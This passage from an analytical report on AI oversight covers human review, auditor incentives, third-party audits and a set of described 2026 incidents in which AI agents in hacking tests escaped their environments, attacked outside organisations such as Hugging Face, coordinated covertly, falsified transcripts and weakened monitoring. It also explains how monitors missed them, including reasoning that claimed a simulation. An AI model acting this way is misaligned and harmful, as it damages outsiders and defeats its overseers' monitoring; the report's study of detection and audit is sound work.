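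The experiments give little support to the idea that the authority to overrule an AI is enough to make human review effective. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, and reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's study could always overrule the AI. Authority may be harder to exercise in a workplace, where an employee who overrules a system may have to explain the cost to a manager.

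The evidence on training is more mixed. In the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people were told how an algorithm worked and used it over several rounds, but they still did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from showing people explanations or the AI's confidence. These findings don't rule out a benefit from longer training with feedback on each mistake, which the interviewed professionals asked for. The results on relative skill suggest that training would help most if it made reviewers better than the system at the task itself, which is difficult and gets harder as AI improves.

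None of these experiments isolates the effect of time. The auditing games suggest that extra time helps mainly people who know where to look. The team in the sandbagging game did poorly despite spending 160 person-hours, whereas Samuel Bowman needed only two hours in the saboteur trial, where an AI auditor's scores showed him which transcripts to open. Both studies are closer to reviewing an AI agent's work than the experiments on scores and grades are, because an agent leaves a long record of actions instead of a single recommendation. But both involved specialists looking for serious faults, so they provide little evidence about how a manager would do with hundreds of refunds to approve.

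Better conditions may therefore help, but an operator can't assume that they have fixed the problem. The retailer could test its own manager by slipping some known correct and some known incorrect refund decisions into the queue. Counting the errors the manager misses and the correct decisions the manager reverses would show whether the review improves the outcome. The retailer could also give the manager only the parts of each case that people judge better than the agent. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided work this way, and the small average gain across them could easily be due to chance.

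### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An outside auditor may be able to find a fault but have a financial reason not to report it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

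Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years with the same factory and the threat of losing a licence for false reports. But regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

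The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year |
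| Re-checks | No routine re-checks | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings match the re-checks |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

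Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, which makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

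Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

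The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and they often remained above the limit. This is probably because more honest audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than 1.5 times the limit.

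The new system also did not increase participation. Each year, about three in ten plants submitted no audit. Duflo and colleagues suspect that very dirty plants were more likely to skip the audit under the old system.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution readings in audit reports rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee were too low to cover the measurements, auditors would be tempted to skip them, even if a lottery had assigned the work.

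### What AI audits could borrow

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe similar conflicts of interest in AI. Much of the policy they reviewed concentrated on audits that companies carry out or commission themselves. They cite an outside consultancy's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue, whose role in publishing the findings distorted how they were reported. They list how auditors are selected and paid among the features that determine whether audits work.

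Random assignment and pooled fees could carry over to AI with little change. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one at random for each company and pay the auditor from a levy on the industry. The fee would have to cover the full cost of the work. The list would also need more than two or three specialist firms, because with so few, auditors would have more reason to please companies they were likely to audit later. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn how a client works, as it would with an AI developer.

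Re-checks are harder to copy because they need a result that a second examiner can reproduce. In Gujarat, the auditors and engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, and the law set a numerical limit for each. An AI auditor's test results come closest to this if the company keeps the exact version of the system that was tested. A second auditor could send the refund agent the same 500 complaints to check whether the first auditor reported the results honestly, but would need to repeat the tests several times because the agent's answers vary.

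Many AI audits also require judgements that have no agreed measure. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether an answer is flattering or an agent exceeded its instructions, as a person and an AI judge sometimes did in Lim and Neo's audits. If auditors earned a bonus for matching a second auditor, they would have a reason to report what they expected the other to report. They would also lose the bonus if they reported a real fault that the second auditor missed.

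Claims about hidden faults are even harder to check, because a second auditor who also finds nothing may have missed the same fault. Planting faults could partly solve this problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could similarly give auditors several versions of a model, some with a planted fault, and pay them more for finding faults and less for raising false alarms. This would reward skill and honesty, but only in finding and reporting faults like those the regulator had thought to plant.

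The Gujarat trial also depended on a regulator that was willing to act. Raji and colleagues warn that companies may ignore the results of an AI audit. The Gujarat results give little reason to expect an AI company to change its system if nobody can penalise the company for what an honest audit finds.

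## What the 2026 incidents show about who notices a failure

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into or interfered with outsiders' systems, mostly during tests run by the agents' developers. Nobody had planted these failures, so they give some idea of who notices a real one and how long it takes. In the two best-documented cases, the developer's own staff discovered what their models had done, but only after another company had publicly disclosed a problem of its own.

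### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Instead, they got online, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity on internal accounts, but nothing at that stage connected the alert to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and that this separate activity set off the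 alert.

While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that its own inquiry had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore recognised its own agents' work nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's production servers, on 11 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the alert might never have come, and discovery would have depended on Hugging Face tracing the server name.

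### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents using the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test.

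By the end of 4 July, the agents had overloaded that service and knocked it out. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, tightened restrictions and allowed hacking tests to resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

Monitoring therefore raised at least two alerts in the two weeks before the attack, and people investigated both but did not recognize what they meant. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication, although other staff had seen signs of it in May and June. Counting alerts would make this monitoring look effective, but it did not prevent the attack.

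OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and it admitted weaknesses in how staff escalated early signs of trouble.

On 27 June, the test kept running because nobody had decided that it had to stop. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

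### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps the investigators had pointed out in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

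OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the agents' search for the solutions themselves.

METR also checked whether its records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this sample, it estimated that agents whose transcripts it had collected wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

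The investigation barely covers who noticed the failure. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the alert on 19 July. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a repeat. The evidence for the dates of the internal warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no fee, but it acknowledges a pressure similar to the one on the Gujarat auditors, because it depends on good relations with AI companies. It worried that the report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR says this worry affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its findings.

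There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. One failed to make clear that an action against Hugging Face was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of its AI analysts lying but was not confident it would have noticed one.

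GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme grades an audit's independence by its weakest point. By that standard, METR's organisational independence could not make up for using the same model as some of the agents under investigation, or for relying on evidence that OpenAI supplied.

Some of the evidence was also unreliable. METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. It is unclear how to reconcile these two statements. METR found no sign of large-scale falsification, but a successful attempt might have left no trace in the transcripts.

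### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. It had left them off to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it ran some of the agents' records through the AI reviewer that checks risky actions for customers of its coding tool, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In a new test that OpenAI built, giving the models the instructions and software from its products could cut their tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold.

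OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It was already using such monitors on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on this test.

These claims are plausible. METR did not study the question, but thought that the filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had switched the filters off because they would also have blocked the legitimate parts of a hacking test. Even if they would have blocked the attack, this does not show that they could have distinguished it from the test.

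The result for the reasoning monitors is more useful, since OpenAI can run them without stopping the test. However, OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, and it tested the monitors on the same incident. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how seriously staff would have taken the monitors' alert, especially as they had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

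The hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, which is a risk because this attack grew from the work of a few. METR found that the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that a method worked.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done something similar. Anthropic started the check on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

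In each case, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, which Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models attacked real organisations. One got into a company's database. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

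Anthropic, Irregular and the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July all failed to notice the incidents at the time. In one case, the public registry hosting the malicious software automatically removed it within about an hour, so an outside security system had detected part of the problem. But Anthropic learned of the case only from its July review.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained about the three-month delay and noted that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

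The longest delay was about seven months. The AI agent that searched the records for the July review overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR's planned investigation of the incidents. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September. Preparing records for an outside investigator was enough to expose the gap in the July review.

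Anthropic's agreement gives METR a broader scope than it had at OpenAI. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

### How much the wider scan proves

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal sources. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to a second stage, in which Claude reviewed them. People could not have reviewed that many themselves. At one minute per transcript, it would have taken one person more than 70 years of full-time reading.

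The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which is weak evidence that no others exist. If the scan catches any given incident with probability *r*, it would find all four with probability *r*⁴, so a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find these four about 6% of the time. The 95% lower bound on *r* is about 47%.

Even that figure is valid only if the four are a fair sample of all incidents, but they all came from hacking tests built by the same partner. In all of them, Claude had internet access that it should not have had. A scan that detects one is likely to detect the others, so the four may provide little more evidence than a single trial. Anthropic also knew about them before it ran the scan.

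Either stage could miss an unfamiliar kind of incident. Claude never reviewed the 472 million transcripts in which the first stage found no sign of internet access. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the work of other Claude models and might have accepted the same bad excuses they did.

If people read a random sample of 3,000 rejected transcripts and found no incidents, the first stage could still have rejected up to about 472,000 incidents, by the rule of three. Anthropic could learn more by planting invented incidents of several kinds in the records and counting how many the scan finds. METR's completeness check at OpenAI was also more informative, because it started from randomly chosen messages instead of cases the investigators already knew about.

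### Why the earlier checks missed Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal the risk of misconduct this severe. Its staff had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. They have since built such a scenario with their internal version of Petri. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

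The auditing tool could therefore provoke the behaviour once someone knew which situation to set up. The rates are hard to interpret, because the auditor tries to bring out misconduct. In all the runs with harmful actions, the model also correctly believed that the situation was fake in some way.

An earlier evaluation had shown a weak warning sign. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving out the training a mistake.

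Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its automated reviews afterwards generally covered only a sample of transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When monitors flagged flawed training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The usefulness of OpenAI's alerts also depended on the judgement of the people who received them.

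Anthropic also tested existing monitors on the records of the three incidents from its July report. One was the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", which can block a risky action before it happens. Another was an offline monitor, which reads records afterwards and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
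|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's written reasoning removed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the offline monitor to classify the activity as allowed. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input would prevent this, but it would also remove the only clear sign of harm in the internal research model's case. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate an alert from either run, though this would produce more false alarms.

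Anthropic says its newer monitors, which block attempts to escape from a test environment, reliably catch these behaviours. But it built them after the incidents, so their reported success does not show how well they would detect a new kind of failure.

### Three smaller cases

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

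Anthropic's September scan ruled out only incidents as severe as the four it knew about, and in October the company reported milder ones. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police still objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

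The third case came from a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and said no harm had resulted.

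The institute later replayed the scenario with some details changed (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. But when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic saw something similar when it replayed its own incident. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm as the evidence that it was on the real internet grew clearer, but it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

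Replays can therefore test an explanation that a transcript leaves open, in this case that the model attacked only because it misunderstood where it was. They are less useful for showing that newer models are safer, because the newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays but also said more often that they were being tested.

### What incident records leave out

The records contain only failures that somebody discovered. Before 23 July, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incidents, although the first had happened in January. A company that reports none may have safer models or may not have looked, so the number of reported incidents is a poor basis for comparing companies.

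How people discover incidents also affects which kinds get recorded. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers that security staff may find, while a wrongly refused refund may leave no such trace. Agents may also interfere with detection. OpenAI reported in October that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

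Most of the known cases arose in testing or internal use, often with safeguards switched off and with instructions to hack something, so they are not evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use, where Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely. They do show that a test can cause real harm, and that developers monitored some of their riskiest tests less closely than their products.

The companies also wrote most of the accounts, sometimes in a hurry. On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had said they believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that judgement. It had replayed the incidents and examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It conceded that it should not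 have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

Anthropic published that correction itself, which counts in its favour, but readers of the first account could not have made it themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. This would make the explanations more reliable, but it would do less to uncover unknown incidents unless the investigators could also search records that the company had not marked as suspicious.

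| Incident | Who noticed, and how | How late | What had missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI linked it to its agents after an alert about its own systems | Nine days after the break-in began; about eight weeks after the first warning | Staff who handled the earlier warnings; reasoning monitors were not running on the test |
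| Claude models attack three real organisations during tests (from April) | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months | Audits before release; reviews of sampled transcripts; Irregular; the two victims Anthropic had reached |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems during a test (January) | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About seven months | Checks at the time; the AI search in July |
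| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal (June) | Unclear; the Australian government heard in September | About three months | Unclear |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police (July) | Anthropic, which reported it in October | About two months | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 targets a real software project in a UK AI Security Institute test (July) | The institute, which was running the test | Public by 4 August | Anthropic's audit of the model before release |

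## Outside investigations of systems already in use

METR could study the 2026 incidents only because OpenAI invited it in and Anthropic later agreed to do the same. Other auditors test a product as ordinary customers, or get records from an organisation that uses it. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) call an audit third-party if the auditor has no contract with the company being audited. They credit such audits with much of the public's awareness of harm from algorithms. The best-known examples concern simpler systems than today's AI agents, and in each, the auditors had an independent way to tell when the system was wrong.

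### Face analysis before and after a public audit

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++). Their audit, published in February 2018 as Gender Shades, needed only the black-box access that any paying developer had.

Finding suitable photographs was harder. In one standard collection, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people, so a service could fail on most of them and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in this new set.

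All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 21% to 35%. For lighter-skinned men, no service's error rate exceeded 0.8%. Poor photographs could have explained the difference, so the researchers looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of high and consistent quality. Every mistake Microsoft's service made on those portraits involved a darker-skinned woman.

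The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before they became public. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. A follow-up audit in August 2018 used the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Service | Errors on all faces, 2017 | Errors on all faces, 2018 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
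|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

The researchers had not shared their photographs with anyone, so the companies could not have trained on them. The companies could have collected similar portraits, which are public. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos is weak evidence that naming a company helped. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may also have been improving, and five companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

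The error rates also leave out photographs in which a service found no face, so a service that often failed to detect darker faces would have looked more accurate than it was.

IBM reported a larger improvement than the follow-up audit found. The company said it had cut its service's error rate nearly tenfold (The Mercury News, *Less biased facial recognition?*, 2018). On the auditors' photographs, the overall error rate fell less than threefold, and the rate for darker-skinned women fell by about half. IBM may have used different images or settings, but a customer who wanted to know whether the original fault was gone would still learn more from the repeated test.

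### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

US hospitals and insurers use algorithms to pick out patients who need extra care. Such tools affect more than 200 million people, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

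The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and its users treated the result as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

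An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately might well have passed it. Checking whether it used race would not have helped either, because race was not an input. The discovery depended on a large health system's records, which covered more than 100,000 patient-years. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as what later happened to the patients. They could therefore compare the scores with illness instead of cost.

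HealthExec reported that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. This is good evidence that they had found the cause, but patients cannot tell from it whether their own hospital has adopted a corrected version.

### A sepsis warning tested by a customer

Hospitals can also check a product they have bought against their own records. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

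They calculated how often the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its information for customers, but the figure in Michigan was 63%.

Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level the researchers studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays, or nearly 7,000, and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. About seven in eight of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. Staff had often begun treating the rest without the model's help, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

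Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Doctors also do not fully agree on the definition of sepsis, which may explain part of the gap. The study covered only one health system. But buyers had only Epic's figures until a customer checked them. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

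The researchers did not need to see inside the model. They needed its scores and the later diagnoses, and the hospital already had both.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Outcomes are harder to obtain in welfare, where officials usually learn that an application was faulty only if someone investigates it. In 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam had built to select welfare applications for closer examination. The city had tried hard to make the model fair, and it gave the journalists unusually good access to information about how the model worked and had performed.

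An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The city adjusted the weight given to different cases in the training data, which reduced the disparity in tests on past cases. In a 2023 pilot on new applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

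Amsterdam ended the project after its own pilot on live cases exposed the problem. The journalists published well after that, so their investigation did not cause the decision. It did let outsiders see why a model that had passed its fairness tests failed in use, which few governments or companies have allowed.

### Chatbots on voting questions

Chatbots answer questions on almost any subject, and auditors have no agreed standard for judging many of the answers. Questions about voting are an exception, because election offices publish the dates, rules and candidates.

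In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, a test conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of seven chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

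Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the public website.

The objection is reasonable in principle. The organisers of an earlier test, in which about 50 experts rated five models' answers, acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public websites. Repeating the questions on the website is the right way to check, though readers would need both sets of error rates to compare the results. Even if the website had done better, the results from the developer interface would matter to people who use products built on it.

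*The Washington Post* ran a larger test, asking six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, report frequent mistakes in more than 3,000 guides, including a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The chatbots did not name the address's congressional district in 48% of cases, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time.

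The chatbots' ranking depends on how an auditor treats missing answers. Across all guides, about 41% gave the right district, 11% gave a wrong one and 48% gave none. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but mainly because they usually named no district. An auditor who counts only wrong answers would rank these three highest. Whether they deserve that depends on whether voters then look up the district elsewhere, which the test did not measure.

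The reporters also traced some errors to their source. For an address in Georgia, ChatGPT had relied on a small website, much of it written by AI, that placed the county in the wrong district. The site's owner corrected the page. Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors in its assistant Alexa+ and stopped it from making voter guides. OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT answers such requests. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* similarly reports that the group's research led to more reliable safeguards in the German version of Copilot in 2024.

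Error rates from different tests are not comparable. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. That is more than double the 14% in the seven-chatbot test, but Forum AI's questions covered more than voting logistics, and a long answer is more likely to contain a mistake.

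Answers can also depend on the user. States United's *AI and Elections* tested Google's AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of visiting sites sceptical of elections. Under every condition tested, the AI services did not consistently direct voters to their state's official website. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying such differences but said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, as Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

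The testers chose the questions in all these tests. Only the companies could work out, from their logs, how many voters received a wrong answer and on which topics.

### An assurance trial at a housing agency

Some outside examiners spend most of their time talking to staff. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues published a trial of their assurance method on two systems, one of them a tool that a public agency was developing to help allocate housing. The method calls for interviews, a review of data and documents, and two grades for each stage of the work, one for the process that staff followed and one for the results. Grades range from "lagging" to "industry-leading."

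At the housing agency, two researchers from the team examined the tool while it was still in testing. They interviewed seven people: three who had designed and built it, one leader and three intended users. One user wanted to know how the tool would affect people seeking housing but had no way to find out. The researchers also learned that three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some knowledge of the early decisions had been lost.

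Sending test cases to the tool would have revealed neither problem. At the other organisation, a large private company, a designer said in an interview that the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", because it had not adequately consulted the product's intended users. The company had already abandoned that system.

But the trial covered only part of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect either tool's underlying data, performance measurements or documentation, and they did not interview anyone in need of housing. They therefore could not establish whether the tool would send help to the right people. They also did not check later whether the agency acted on the findings. They acknowledge that a real test of effectiveness would require following organisations for years and comparing those that used the method with those that did not.

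For now, the trial supports the modest claim that a few hours of interviews can turn up organisational problems worth fixing. The two outside experts who judged the method favourably did so after a ten-minute presentation, so their approval adds little evidence.

### Meta and the regulators' searches

Obermeyer and colleagues could trust their records partly because nobody had prepared them for an audit. Regulators in Japan did not have this advantage when they used Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable collection of the advertisements on its platforms, to check how many were scams. Meta knew about the searches. Internal documents obtained by Reuters called them a "simple test" of the company's work against scams, according to the Reuters report as published in Carrier Management (2025).

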